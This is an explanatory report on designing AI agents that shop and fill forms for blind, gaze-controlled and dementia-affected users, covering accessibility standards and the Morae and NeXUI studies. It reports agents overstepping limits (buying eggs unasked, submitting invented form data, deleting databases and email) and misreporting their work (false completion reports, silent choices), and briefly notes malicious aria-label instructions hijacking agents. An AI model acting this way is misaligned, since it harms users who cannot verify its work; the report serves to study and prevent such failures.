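# How AI agents should act, confirm and report for users who cannot check their work

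## Who cannot check an agent's work, and which part of checking they lose

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for a person by operating software, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. That person is called the agent's principal. In a typical task, the principal asks for milk, bread and sparkling water by Thursday evening, and the agent opens a grocery shop's website, searches, fills the basket, chooses a delivery slot and pays. The usual safeguard against mistakes, such as the wrong milk in the basket, is that the principal sees them on the screen and corrects them.

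Some users cannot do this checking. Suppose three people ask an agent to place the same order. One is blind and hears web pages through speech software. Another cannot move his arms or speak, and controls his computer with his eyes. The third has dementia. She can see the screen and press any button, but she may have forgotten what she wanted by the time the agent asks her to approve the basket. An agent could help all three a great deal, since ordering unaided is slow or impossible for them. But they would also have trouble noticing its mistakes, each for a different reason.

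Agents that can take such an order are now consumer products. Meta released Muse in September 2026, and ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) lists ordering groceries, sending emails, booking appointments and calling customer service among its uses. OpenAI opened its agents, called dots, to ChatGPT Plus subscribers on 2 December 2026. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes assistants that work across a person's apps, monitor bills and websites, and start a refund request once the person approves. Dots can also sign in to websites with stored passwords, according to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026), and US Plus subscribers can complete purchases inside ChatGPT, again with their approval. Such approval is a useful check only to the extent that people know what they are approving.

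When Muse appeared, *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) reported that most consumers say they do not trust AI enough to let it spend their money. They can do their own shopping instead, but disabled people may not have that choice. In seven focus groups with 20 people who had a range of disabilities, *I Don't Trust it, but I Use it* (Johnson, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) found that many kept using generative AI out of necessity, although they were sceptical of it.

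### What the agent perceives and what a screen reader presents

An agent that shops on ordinary websites is a computer-use agent, an AI system that operates software by reading the screen or the page's structure and by clicking and typing. The agent's software takes a screenshot, the model chooses an action such as clicking a button, the software performs it, and a new screenshot shows the model what changed. This loop repeats until the model judges the task finished and writes a report. Many agents also show an action trace, a record of the steps taken.

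Besides screenshots, agents use the kind of information found in the accessibility tree, a structured list of a page's controls that browsers and operating systems keep for assistive software. Each entry gives a control's role (button, checkbox), name ("Add to basket") and state (ticked, unavailable). This helps because it is hard to click the right spot from a screenshot alone, a difficulty that *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) gives as a reason for supplying both. The browser agent in the *Morae* field study (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) worked mainly from the page's code. It discarded everything invisible, kept the interactive elements that had a role or label, numbered them, and let the model choose among them.

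A screen reader uses much the same information and turns it into speech or braille, one element at a time. Where a sighted shopper sees twenty bottles of water at once, a screen-reader user hears a heading, then a product name, then a price, then "Add to basket, button", and presses a key to move on. Experienced users jump between headings or use shortcuts, but they still get the page in sequence. If the agent clicks something further down, the screen reader stays where the user left it, and the user hears nothing unless the page or the agent's software announces the change. The agent may also have information about the order that the user lacks, such as a red "substitute item" label that appears in its screenshot but never reached the accessibility tree.

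Sighted people can follow an agent because it works roughly as they do. For *A11y-CUA Dataset*, Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues (2026) recorded eight sighted people and eight blind or low-vision people doing 60 everyday computer tasks. The sighted participants mostly used the mouse, while the others mostly used the keyboard. When the researchers made Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, use the keyboard so that its steps would resemble a blind user's, the share of tasks it completed fell from 78.3% to 41.7%. Much stronger models have since replaced it, and the gap may well have narrowed.

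### Four parts of oversight

Checking an agent takes several abilities, which a sighted, able-bodied user rarely tells apart because they have them all. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 695 documented incidents by what a person can "know, see, stop, and undo" when an agent fails. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) describes delegation as deciding what the AI should do, what to inspect and when to take back control. For someone who hands over a whole task, these abilities make up four parts of checking: saying what is wanted, following the work as it happens, judging the result, and stopping the agent or undoing what it did.

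| Principal | Saying what is wanted | Following the work | Judging the result | Stopping or undoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind, uses a screen reader | Kept, but the options on the page may be unknown | Mostly lost | Kept for text, lost for what only a picture shows | Kept, if something reveals the need in time |
| Controls a computer by gaze | Kept, but slow | Kept | Kept | Often too slow |
| Has dementia | Kept for many present choices | Hard over a long task | Hard when it depends on remembering the request | Can press the button, may not know when to |

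The blind shopper can speak or type her order as well as anyone, but she has difficulty once the agent starts work. Colazzo and Anzillotti (2026), in *"Zooming In" on Agentic Web Browsers as Assistive Technologies*, watched one low-vision engineer use Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, through its voice interface. Comet showed its activity as a coloured animation around the page and made no sound while it worked. During a long delay, he understood that it was still running because he could just make out the animation and knew that such systems take time. A person with no sight would have had no signal that it was still working. The shopper can check the result more easily when it is text, such as an order confirmation she can read line by line, but she cannot see whether a photograph shows glass or plastic bottles.

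The man who controls his computer with his eyes can read the screen but has difficulty using the controls. *Eye-Tracking-Driven Control in Daily Task Assistance for Assistive Robotic Arms* (2026) describes a robot arm for people with severe physical disabilities in which gaze is the only input. The user looks at a pictogram for a set length of time, called the dwell time, and the arm then performs the task by itself. The delay is needed because people look at many things they don't mean to select. On a computer, it makes a detailed instruction laborious to spell out, so the man is likely to give a short one and leave more to the agent. He also can't stop the agent until he has found the stop button and held his gaze on it.

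The second problem matters more the faster the agent acts. In one incident that Wang and colleagues collected, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. In another, a woman saw an agent deleting her email and repeatedly told it from her phone to stop. It had deleted more than 200 messages by the time she got to her computer and ended the process. A man who cannot leave his chair cannot get to another device to do this, so the chance to undo an action matters more to him than a stop button. Wang and colleagues point out that an action can be undone only if it leaves intact whatever is needed to reverse it. A grocery order, for example, can be undone until the van is loaded.

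The woman with dementia can see everything and reach every button, but that may do little to help her check the agent's work. Alzheimer's disease makes it hard to keep up calendars, reminders and to-do lists. *AI-Care* (2026) proposes an agent for these everyday tasks, but overseeing an agent requires the same abilities. She has to follow a process for several minutes and then compare the result with what she requested at the start. She can still very often say, when asked, that she would like oranges today and not apples. *Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care* (2026) therefore treats the capacity to decide as specific to a particular decision at a particular time, and warns against inferring it from the diagnosis. It also recommends few choices, stable phrasing and explanations that the person can hear again. A relative could fill some of the gaps, and the law in some countries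 provides for supported decision-making, in which a person makes their own decisions with help from someone they choose. But according to *AI-Care*, at least a quarter of older adults with Alzheimer's disease or a related dementia live alone, so a design that relies on a helper in the room will fail many of them.

Real people fit these three types only loosely. The engineer in the Comet study is blind in one eye and has less than a twentieth of normal vision in the other. He magnifies the screen and inverts its colours but does not use speech synthesis in his ordinary computer work, so an agent that sent its updates only to screen readers would not reach him. Among the blind and low-vision participants whom Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues recorded, some moved through pages element by element and others jumped around with shortcuts. Some people who point with their eyes can also speak, which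 gives them a much quicker way to say "stop". A person's dementia varies from morning to evening, and it can come with poor sight or unsteady hands. An agent should therefore base its behaviour on which of the four parts of checking the person can do that day, with the equipment they have, because relying on the answer to "are you blind?" would get many of these people wrong.

What someone loses depends on the agent's design as well as on their impairment. Wang and colleagues include a sighted user who asked an agent to tidy their desktop, could not see which files it was removing, and lost a folder holding about fifteen years of family photographs. They argue that what people can see, stop and undo depends heavily on how a developer has set up the agent, above all on how much it does between contacts with the user. The incidents come from press reports and public databases, so they don't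 show how often this happens, but they do show that a design can stop anyone from following the agent's work. By the same reasoning, a design can restore some of that ability. If an agent spoke a short update at each step, the first row of the table would look better.

### Three failures behind the same message

The agent reports that the groceries are ordered and will arrive on Thursday at six. Everything may be fine, but if it isn't, at least three different things could have happened.

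The agent may have done the wrong thing, such as buying cow's milk when the order was for oat milk, or buying when the principal only wanted prices. In 2025 a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator, an early computer-use agent, to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31, "all on its own" as he put it. In the Comet study the agent filled in a form on a public administration website with invented data without asking for confirmation.

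An agent may also choose between acceptable options without telling the user. Peng and colleagues describe an agent that picked one of several equally cheap sparkling waters for a blind shopper without mentioning the others, and Comet chose a product option for its user in the same way. Nobody can catch this by comparing the order with the request, because the order satisfies the request. The user loses the chance to decide and may never learn that there was a choice.

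The agent may also have reported wrongly; for example, the shop may have declined the card, so that there is no order. A false completion report is a statement that a task is done when it is not done, or not done as the principal wanted. An agent can also wrongly report that something can't be done. In the trial by Kodandaram and colleagues, an agent reported that Word had no option for the margins a blind user wanted, when it did. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, sorted 6,623 complaints about agents' conduct from Reddit, and in 10.3% of them the agent had misreported its own actions. Most of the complaints came from programmers' forums, and people post what annoys them, so the figure is a share of complaints and not agents' error rate.

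A sighted shopper can tell these cases apart by opening the basket. The blind shopper cannot, because he or she has only the agent's message. The man who uses his eyes can, though perhaps only after the commit point, the action that makes the order take effect (here, pressing Pay). To the woman with dementia, a wrong purchase and a silent choice may look identical, because she would have to remember whether she had asked for oat milk. The distinction still matters to the agent's designer, because each case needs a different safeguard. A wrong action has to come to light before the commit point, a silent choice requires a question while the options are still open, and a wrong report requires evidence from another source, such as the shop's own record of the order. A single "Shall I go ahead?" before payment will not reliably provide any of these safeguards, since the agent words the question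 and may leave out the choice or misdescribe the basket.

Mittal and colleagues also showed descriptions of 23 kinds of failure to 73 people who used agents regularly, 45% of them software engineers. The more serious participants thought a kind of failure was, the harder they expected it to be to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). They rated misreported actions, and consequential actions taken without asking, as both serious and hard to notice. These are opinions about short scenarios, not measurements of what people actually catch. Participants dealt with misreporting by checking the work by hand. One inspected every change and no longer relied on the agent's summary. Of the three shoppers, only the man who uses his eyes could readily do the same.

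Hu, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Assistive Agents Need Accessibility Alignment* that better models will not make special provisions for these users unnecessary, because developers build and test agents on the assumption that users can easily check results, try again and recover from mistakes. A blind user cannot count on being able to do any of these. Their evidence is a survey of 778 assistance tasks drawn from 417 publications, which is stronger evidence of what researchers think blind people need help with than of how current agents fail them. There is also some sign that agents are improving. In the Reddit data, complaints that agents ignored instructions or departed from a plan fell from 31.4% of the total in January 2025 to 20.7% in June 2026, although a share can fall merely because other complaints grow.

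Wrong actions will probably become rarer, then, and false reports may too. Silent choices are less likely to go away by themselves, because getting better at reading web pages won't tell an agent which flavour somebody likes. The agent can learn that from past orders, as OpenAI promises of its dots, or it can ask. A principal who cannot inspect the order gains less from a falling error rate than one who can, because if one order in a hundred is wrong, its report will sound like the other ninety-nine.

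## Web accessibility rules for announcing and confirming changes

Long before there were agents, web developers had to deal with page changes that screen readers don't announce. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, addresses this problem in its Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG). The guidelines also require a safeguard against mistakes when a page takes people's money or deletes their data. According to HTTP Archive, a project that surveys the state of the web, the European Accessibility Act holds many websites and apps to a standard that refers to WCAG, and US rules hold state and local government sites to WCAG 2.1. But W3C wrote these requirements for users who press the buttons themselves. When an agent presses them instead, a page can meet all the requirements without the user learning what happened.

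### From a change on the page to speech

Suppose the blind shopper orders without an agent. She presses "Add to basket" next to a carton of oat milk, and a counter at the top of the page goes from "0 items" to "1 item". Her screen reader is still at the button. She will hear about the counter only if the shop's developers made it a live region, a part of the page whose changes a screen reader announces without the user moving there. The steps are roughly these:

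1. A script on the page changes the counter's text.
2. The browser updates its model of the page and, from that, the accessibility tree.
3. Because the new text lies in a live region, the browser sends a notice through the operating system's accessibility interface.
4. The screen reader picks up the notice, with the new text and the level of urgency that the developers gave it.
5. The screen reader speaks the text or shows it in braille, and the shopper's place on the page stays the same.

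A polite announcement waits until the screen reader has finished speaking, while a more urgent, assertive one interrupts it. Developers usually set the level by giving the region a role from ARIA (Accessible Rich Internet Applications), a vocabulary that adds information for assistive software to a page's code. The status and log roles are polite. Status suits a message such as "1 item", and log suits messages that arrive in sequence. The alert role is assertive and suits a message such as "Your card was declined". W3C's *Understanding SC 4.1.3 Status Messages (Level AA)* also lists a newer method, ariaNotify, which lets a script pass a message such as "half done" straight to the screen reader.

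Developers can also move the focus, the point on the page that receives the user's typing. When a dialog opens and takes the focus, the screen reader reads it out. This is hard for the user to miss, but it interrupts what she was doing. Knowbility, an accessibility organisation, advises developers to move the focus only for critical or expected changes.

Screen readers often fail to announce changes that appear on screen. If a script inserts a live region and its text at the same time, the screen reader may not announce the text because it hadn't yet detected the region. a11ybot, a reference site on the guidelines, advises putting an empty region on the page from the start and filling it later. If the code treats only the number as new, a shopper hears "three" when the screen shows "3 items". When a "please wait" message disappears, sighted users can see that the wait is over, but the screen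 reader announces nothing, so W3C suggests adding a message such as "system available". Some messages also contain no text for a screen reader to speak. The Hong Kong Digital Policy Office's *WCAG 2.2 Success Criterion 4.1.3* gives the example of a spinning logo with the word "Searching" drawn into the picture.

Too many announcements also cause trouble. An assertive message may cut off the price the shopper was waiting to hear, and a dialog that opens while she is typing can make her lose the rest of her sentence. She also can't skim a live region as she would a page, because the screen reader speaks it word for word. W3C warns against making an application too "chatty" and recommends testing with users to find the right amount of announcements.

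An agent can make changes faster than a screen reader can announce them. If the agent adds three products in six seconds, and the screen reader needs two seconds per message plus time to finish what it was already reading, the shopper may hear an outdated "1 item" message when the agent is already choosing a delivery slot.

### Status messages when the agent presses the button

WCAG's numbered requirements are called success criteria, and 4.1.3 covers status messages. A status message is text that informs the user of an error, a wait, the progress of a process or the result of an action, and that appears without a change of context, such as a new page or a dialog that takes the focus. After a search, for example, the text "18 results returned" is a status message, but the list of results is not. The page's code must identify status messages "through role or properties" so that assistive software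 can present them without moving the user's focus.

Criterion 4.1.3 applies only to messages that a site already displays. W3C says its purpose "is not to force authors to generate new status messages". That is reasonable when users do the work themselves, since someone who has just typed a six doesn't need to be told that the quantity is now six. When an agent types it, the user may need to be told, but the page still produces no message. In the Comet study, the agent filled in an official form with invented data, and a form that fully met 4.1.3 could have accepted those entries without announcing them.

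Where the agent works determines whether she hears the messages that do exist. If it clicks in the tab she has open, it triggers the page's live regions just as she would, and "14 results returned" may interrupt her while she is reading something else. If it works in a browser on its developer's servers, her screen reader cannot pick up the same messages, even when the shop's code has no faults.

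The wording is also a problem. "Five items", one of W3C's examples, is enough for someone who has just pressed "Add to basket", but someone who asked an agent for groceries four minutes ago and has been doing something else since needs to know what the items are and whether the agent has finished.

So the agent's developer has to provide the messages, because the shop does not know what she asked for. If the agent has a panel built as web content, criterion 4.1.3 applies to the panel's progress messages. W3C's examples include an icon that means "busy", for which the screen reader should announce "application busy". Comet's coloured animation served the same purpose as that icon but had no announcement. The criterion may or may not formally cover the frame of a browser.

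### Reversible, checked or confirmed

Success criterion 3.3.4 deals with mistakes that are costly to make. It covers pages on which a user takes on a legal commitment, makes a financial transaction, changes or deletes stored data that she controls, or submits answers to a test. City of Calgary, in its guidance on the criterion, mentions non-refundable airline tickets and share orders. W3C's *Error Prevention (Legal, Financial, Data)* (2008) gives three safeguards, of which a page must offer at least one:

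- **Reversible:** the user can undo the submission.
- **Checked:** the page looks for errors in what she entered and lets her correct them.
- **Confirmed:** she has a way of "reviewing, confirming, and correcting information before finalizing the submission".

The requirement has been in every version of WCAG since 2.0, according to DAISY's *Error Prevention (Legal, Financial, Data)*. It is at level AA, the middle of three levels and the one that laws usually adopt.

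Each safeguard protects users less when an agent fills in the page. Checking catches a postcode with a missing digit, but a carton of cow's milk is a valid entry, and so were the invented details in the Comet study if they had the right format. A confirmation step helps more if the user reaches it. According to a11ybot, it has to be a separate view where the user can make corrections, and a button that becomes active once she ticks a box is not enough. But an agent can load that view, find the items it meant to buy, and click "Confirm", so the shop can meet the criterion without the shopper having reviewed anything.

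Reversal is the most useful of the three to someone who discovers a mistake late, as long as she discovers it while she can still reverse it. If the shop accepts cancellations until Wednesday night, she has to know by then that the milk is wrong. The message "Your order is complete" doesn't show her that, and a11ybot warns developers against mistaking such a message for a means of recovery.

Criterion 3.3.4 also leaves out much of what agents do, such as emailing an employer or posting a comment under the user's name, because these actions usually create no legal commitment and move no money. Criterion 3.3.6 extends the same protection to everything a user submits, but it belongs to the strictest level, AAA, which sites aiming for AA don't have to meet. An agent therefore needs a longer list of commit points than 3.3.4 provides.

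### A ten-step purchase in four messages

An invented order shows how much an agent can leave out. The blind shopper asks for a litre of a particular oat milk, a sliced wholemeal loaf and six bottles of a particular sparkling water, by Thursday evening. She has named the products, so the agent doesn't need to ask her to make any choices while it shops.

| Step | What happens on the page | What the shopper hears |
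|---|---|---|
| 1. Open the shop and sign in | New page | "I'm starting your order at Greenway. I'll stop before paying." |
| 2. Search for the oat milk | "14 results returned" | Nothing |
| 3. Add one carton | "1 item" | Nothing |
| 4. Search for the loaf | "31 results returned" | Nothing |
| 5. Add one loaf | "2 items" | Nothing |
| 6. Search for the water | "20 results returned" | Nothing |
| 7. Add six bottles | "8 items" | "The milk, bread and water are in the basket. Next is the delivery time." |
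| 8. Choose a delivery slot | "Your slot: Thursday, 6 to 7 pm" | Nothing |
| 9. Open the checkout | New page | The confirmation |
| 10. Press Pay, if she agrees | "Processing payment", then a new page | The result |

The shop's site produces eight status messages and three new pages, and the shopper hears four things. The messages at steps 1 and 7 are polite, because nothing goes wrong if she hears them a little late. If the site is slow, the agent should add "Still working" from time to time, or play a short sound, as Morae does. The agent's panel can keep a full list of steps for her to read if she wants, without the screen reader announcing each line.

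Step 9 needs a confirmation, a stop at which the agent states what it is about to do and waits for an answer. It could read:

> You have not paid yet. Pay £9.35 to Greenway with your Visa card ending 4021?
>
> One carton of oat milk, 1 litre, £1.90.
>
> One sliced wholemeal loaf, £1.45.
>
> Six bottles of sparkling water, 1 litre each, £3.00. They look like plastic in the photo. The description doesn't mention the material.
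>
> Delivery, £3.00. Thursday 10 December, 6 to 7 in the evening, to your home address.
>
> You can cancel for free until 10 on Wednesday night.
>
> Buttons: Read the shop's own order page. Change something. Cancel. Pay £9.35.

The text opens with the state of the order, because a listener may catch only the first sentence. If the agent had departed from the request, for example by replacing an out-of-stock loaf, that change would come next, before the items that match what she wanted. In the remark about the bottles, the agent tells her something that only the picture shows and makes clear that it is guessing.

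This is far too long for a live region. It belongs in a dialog, as ordinary text that she can read line by line and repeat. The dialog should take the focus, which she can reasonably expect after the message at step 1, and place it on the first line. If the focus landed on the Pay button, pressing Enter for something else would buy the groceries. The Escape key should cancel, as a11ybot recommends. The button repeats the amount because screen-reader users often jump from button to button and hear only the labels. For the man who controls his computer with his eyes, Pay should also be well away from the text, so that reading doesn't trigger it. The woman with dementia would need a shorter version that begins with what she asked for, as the usual guidance for people with cognitive disabilities recommends.

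The agent must take the items and prices from the checkout page, because a confirmation based on its own plan would repeat any mistake it made when filling the basket. The agent may still misread the page, so the first button leads to the shop's own order page, which the agent did not write. A shop that meets 3.3.4 by confirmation already has such a page.

After she chooses Pay, the agent can truthfully say only "I'm sending the payment". Once the shop's page shows an order number, the agent can say "The shop has accepted your order, number 58213. You paid £9.35, and it arrives on Thursday between 6 and 7." If no number appears, she needs an assertive message: "The shop hasn't confirmed your order. I don't know whether the payment went through, and I haven't tried again."

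### NeXUI, a test of acting and explaining

Most tests of computer-use agents check only whether the task got done. *Navigation Alone Is Not Enough* (Patapati, 2026) introduces NeXUI, a benchmark that also scores what the agent tells a blind user along the way. It has 225 tasks on 16 interfaces, among them accessibility demonstrations, prototypes of public services and web applications that require a login. The tasks include opening settings, filling in forms, recovering from a form's error messages and checking whether a change took effect. At each step the model receives the goal, the page's state and the available actions, then chooses an action and writes a short explanation.

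In 43 of the tasks, the agent must stop at some point and ask. In one of these, the agent enters the details of a payment to a contact and succeeds if it stops before pressing the final button. If it presses the button without asking, it commits a critical safety violation and fails the task.

The scorer checks whether each explanation fits the chosen action, refers to information in the current state and connects the step to the user's goal. The agent must not claim a change before it can be observed. This rule guards against one kind of false completion report, in which an agent treats a click as if it were the result. When the agent clicks "Add to basket", it may explain that it is adding the milk, but it may say that the milk is in the basket only when the next state shows it there. If the model also states in a structured form what it expects to happen, the scorer can compare that with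 the next recorded state.

Patapati tested three models from Google's Flash line on a subset of 25 tasks. Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded on 44% of them, with an average explanation score of 0.74. The two older models, both from 2025, were Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 40% and 0.68, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with 4% and 0.40. The difference between 44% and 40% is one task. The models also worked from text alone, without the screenshots that many agents use, and Flash models are the cheaper part of Google's range. The figures are therefore a poor guide to what the best agents of late 2026 can do. The paper also doesn't give separate results for tasks with a stopping point, so they don't show how often a model would have paid without asking.

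NeXUI is also limited because each task is a recorded sequence of page states with one accepted path. If an agent takes another sensible route, such as opening the basket before searching for bread, the move is invalid and the run ends. The run also ends if the agent asks the user anything. The benchmark can therefore reward stopping before payment, but it cannot test whether an agent asks a useful question halfway through and uses the answer well. Recorded states are also poorly suited to studying timing, such as a payment that hangs for thirty seconds. The scorer compares explanations with page states and written criteria, which does not establish that a person listening to them could follow the task. Patapati proposes richer paths and using screenshots as next steps.

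### The W3C's October 2026 paper on agents

W3C has begun to consider what agents should mean for its standards. *W3C and the State of the Web in the AI Era* (Le Hegaret, 2026) sets out its strategy team's view for discussion at the organisation's annual meeting, and is not a standard. Le Hegaret observes that a year earlier many people expected agents to bypass the browser and connect to services directly. He argues that services have kept relying on websites because the browser already handles security and sign-in and, above all, offers "a place for the human to step in". A blind user can step in only if her screen reader can reach that place.

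So far, agents seldom get as far as paying. Le Hegaret cites figures from the security company HUMAN showing that in June 2026, 79% of agents' visits were to product and search pages and 2.3% were to checkout and payment pages. The figures cover one company's network and predate the launch of Muse and dots. They also don't show whether the agents stopped to hand over to a person or whether the users only wanted information.

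Le Hegaret lists among the risks that "users may not meaningfully consent to what an agent does". Cornelißen (2026), in *W3C will Regeln für KI-Agenten im Web*, summarises the paper's proposals, which include real consent before consequential actions, a view of what the agent did, a way to undo it where possible, and the power to withdraw the agent's authority. For payments, they add spending limits, clear receipts and a way to complain. The paper also warns of confirmation fatigue, in which people who have to click OK at every step start doing so without checking what they are approving. Screen-reader users have even more reason to tire of these prompts, because each one takes them away from what they were reading.

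On accessibility, the paper's main principle is "Accessibility for people comes first." Accessibility.build's *W3C's AI Era Paper* (2026) explains that this is meant to keep site owners from writing instructions for agents into the accessibility tree, which they may be tempted to do because agents read it. For example, they might put instructions in aria-label, the attribute that gives a control its spoken name. A screen reader would then read those instructions aloud to the shopper, and a malicious one could make her agent do something she never asked for. The paper asks W3C's ARIA group to write guidance against this. It also asks every group whose technology agents use to draw up two lists, one of the things that make agents dependable and one of the things that keep people safe and in charge. If the two lists conflict, the one for people takes priority.

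The concern about ARIA has some basis. In a June 2026 note added to *OpenAI, ARIA, and SEO*, Roselli (2025) attributes part of a recent decline in web accessibility to misuse of ARIA. He expects more trouble now that Google's site-testing tool describes the accessibility tree as agents' main source of data.

Accessibility.build praises the guidance on ARIA but objects that the parts on consent, handing over to a human, forms and payments do not consider disabled people. The objection is fair, because the paper says people should be able to see what an agent did, but whether that helps the shopper depends on whether the information takes the focus, whether she can have it repeated and whether it comes before the van is loaded. The paper assigns W3C's accessibility architecture group to study what screen-reader users and people with cognitive disabilities need when an agent does the task, which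 may close the gap.

WebMCP is a proposal that would let sites offer agents a set of ready-made actions. Apple's Safari team opposed it in June 2026. *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users* (Grigsby, 2026) quotes the team's view that an agent acting for a user "is, in effect, assistive technology" and should operate a site as the user would. If a site is hard for agents to use, the team would fix the page's ordinary code, which would also help screen-reader users. An agent that works through the page is also easier to check, because it leaves the user a basket and an order page to read. If it orders through a separate channel, the page may show her nothing until the order has been placed, unless the site's developers keep the page updated as the agent acts. The W3C paper leaves the question open.

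It will probably fall to a new Agentic Web Working Group, which the paper proposed. *Reflections from TPAC 2026* (de Vries, 2026) reports that the proposal won broad support at the October meeting. The group's draft charter lists the ARIA group and the accessibility architecture group among those it should coordinate with, according to *AI Agents, Accessibility, and an Uncertain Future for the Web* (Flanagan, 2026). W3C's architecture group has meanwhile published a note, *User Agents* (Yasskin and Capadisli, 2026), which W3C as a whole has not endorsed. The note places AI systems that act on websites for a person in the same class as browsers, and holds that all such software owes its user protection, honesty and loyalty.

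## Morae: an agent that pauses when the user has a choice to make

The shopper in the grocery order above left the agent nothing to choose, but most requests are less precise. If she asks for "the cheapest sparkling water" and three flavours cost the same, the agent has to pick one or ask her. Peng and colleagues designed Morae, a browser agent from 2025, to notice such choices and pause. If Morae overlooks a choice, the user will probably never learn of it, and if it pauses when there is nothing to decide, it wastes her time.

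### Arboretum: helpers who propose clicks

Blind people could approve another person's clicks on a web page before AI agents could click reliably. *Arboretum and Arbility* (Oney, Lundgard and colleagues, 2018) describes a browser, Arbility, that lets a blind person hand a difficult part of a web page to a sighted stranger. Software called Arboretum shares the page. The user browses as usual with her own screen reader. When she gets stuck, she turns on sharing and explains in a chat window what she needs. A worker from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, then sees a copy of her page in its current state, even if the page is behind a password.

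The worker can click on the copy, but this changes nothing on the user's page. Arbility turns the click into a proposal, which describes in words the action and the element it affects. The user can then do one of four things:

- accept, in which case the browser performs the action on her page
- reject
- move her screen reader to the element and examine it herself
- ask the worker to write a better label for it.

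Arbility also stores the actions she accepts, so that she can repeat them on her next visit without a helper.

Nine blind people tried the system on three pages, each with a fact that a screen reader could not reach. The facts were a number drawn into a graphic, a video credit behind a button that responded only to a mouse, and which noodle dishes were spicy, which the menu showed only by red text. All nine people found the number, and eight found each of the other two facts. In an earlier experiment with the same pages, blind people working alone succeeded 0%, 63% and 14% of the time. But the tasks took four to seven minutes on average with the system, while sighted people working alone had needed only one to one and a half minutes.

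Four of the nine people worried about privacy. One said the sites that gave the most trouble were often ones they would hesitate to show anyone. With a software agent instead of a human worker, the user no longer has to show the page to a stranger, though the company that runs the agent may still receive it.

The proposals give the user control over every click, but they don't tell her much about her options. Arbility describes an element by its label, or else its text, or else its element type, so the description may be uninformative on a badly built page, where she most needs help. A proposal to add one sparkling water to the basket also doesn't mention the other two, though a human helper might bring them up in the chat. An agent that asked for approval at every step would ask far too often and could still leave out the alternatives, so Morae's designers needed a way to find the few steps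 where the user has something to decide.

### One week, four users and 576 requests

Peng and colleagues gave four blind or low-vision people a browser agent for a week to find out what they would ask it to do. The participants were an accountant, a teacher, a software engineer and a school administrator, and none had used such an agent before. The agent was a modified version of TaxyAI, an open-source browser extension, running on OpenAI's GPT-4. The participants sent it 638 different messages. Some were greetings or thanks, a few were questions about what a site could do, and 28 requested something impossible, such as booking a hotel on the website of the department store Target. The remaining 576 were feasible requests on 40 platforms, from shops and calendars to document editors.

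The agent reported completing 484 of them. Two annotators compared its reports with the screenshots and logs and found that it had completed only 189 correctly.

| What happened | Requests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reported complete, and correct | 189 | The request matched a single option on the page |
| Reported complete, but the agent failed to carry it out | 113 | It added the "cheapest" item without sorting by price |
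| Reported complete, but the request left out something essential | 107 | It searched for flights on whatever date the site had filled in |
| Reported complete, but several options fitted the request | 75 | It picked one of several equally cheap sparkling waters |
| Reported incomplete | 92 | It could not manage a complicated menu |

The 295 wrong reports differ in how much harm they do. In the 113 failures, the agent reported completing a task it had not completed. In the 107 underspecified requests, it accepted the site's default values or left fields empty, which can make the result useless, as with a flight on the wrong date. The 75 silent choices are more debatable, because the agent did everything the request literally asked for and some users may have been happy with the option it chose. If these count as successes, the agent's reports were right 55% of the time instead of 39%.

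But the participants had hardly any chance to find out whether they would have preferred another option. Peng and colleagues interviewed them after the week and found that in 95% of the ambiguous situations, they had not known there was more than one valid option. One said that without the interview "I wouldn't even know there were multiple choices available at the same price". They mostly noticed when they had left out an obvious detail themselves, such as the time of a meeting. Four people are too few for an exact percentage, but the result is to be expected when users hear only that the item is in the cart.

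The agent had an instruction to ask before any final step with outside effects, such as submitting a purchase or sending a message, and not to ask before adding items to a cart. This is a sensible way to avoid needless questions, but it means the agent has already chosen the water by the time it asks anything.

The participants still wanted to keep an agent. On a handful of tasks, they completed 40% with the agent, at 42 seconds per task, and 25% with a screen reader alone, at 217 seconds per task.

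### How Morae decides whether to pause

Morae extends the same browser agent and uses GPT-4o as its model. At every step, the model receives the user's request, the current page (as simplified code and a screenshot) and the list of actions so far. It then goes through three stages.

Morae first divides its planned actions into critical and non-critical ones. An action is critical if it applies something the user asked for, or if it uncovers information the agent needs to tell whether there is a choice. When the user wants the cheapest water, sorting by price is critical for both reasons.

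The model then writes questions about possible ambiguities, such as whether several products fit the request equally well, whether the site has filled in a value that the user never mentioned, and whether it is clear what she means by "best". It answers each question with "yes", "no", "unanswerable and proceed" or "not important and proceed". The ambiguity indicator, A, is 1 if any answer is "yes" and 0 otherwise. A second indicator, I, is 1 if the agent has recorded enough detail for the user to make an informed choice and 0 otherwise.

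A decision function then turns these results into one of four outcomes:

| Critical actions | A | I | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some remain | any | any | Carries them out |
| All done | 1 | 1 | Pauses and asks the user |
| All done | 1 | 0 | Gathers more details from the site |
| All done | 0 | any | Continues with its plan |

The instructions to the model add an exception to the first row. If the ambiguity affects the critical action itself, the agent should pause at once.

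Suppose a user asks for "the cheapest sweetened sparkling water" on Target's website. Morae's work would go roughly like this:

1. The agent has not yet searched or sorted, and both actions are critical, so it searches.
2. The results appear in the shop's own order. There are many waters, but the agent still has to sort them. A pause here would make the user choose from a list of products that mostly aren't the cheapest.
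3. After sorting, three waters share the lowest price, so A is 1. If the list doesn't show their flavours and ratings, I is 0, and the agent opens the product pages to find them.
4. Both indicators are now 1. The agent plays a tone and pauses. Its panel presents the three waters as radio buttons, with their differences, under headings that a screen reader can jump to.
5. The user chooses lime. Nothing else is unclear, A is 0, and the agent adds the lime water to the cart.

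If one water had been cheaper than all the others, A would have been 0 at the third step, and the agent would have added that water without pausing.

The panel also helps when a request leaves out necessary details. If the user asks for a flight without giving a date, the panel provides fields for the date, ticket type and travel class, and identifies the defaults the site has set. This addresses a problem one participant described in the interviews, which was losing track of what still had to be filled in on a long form.

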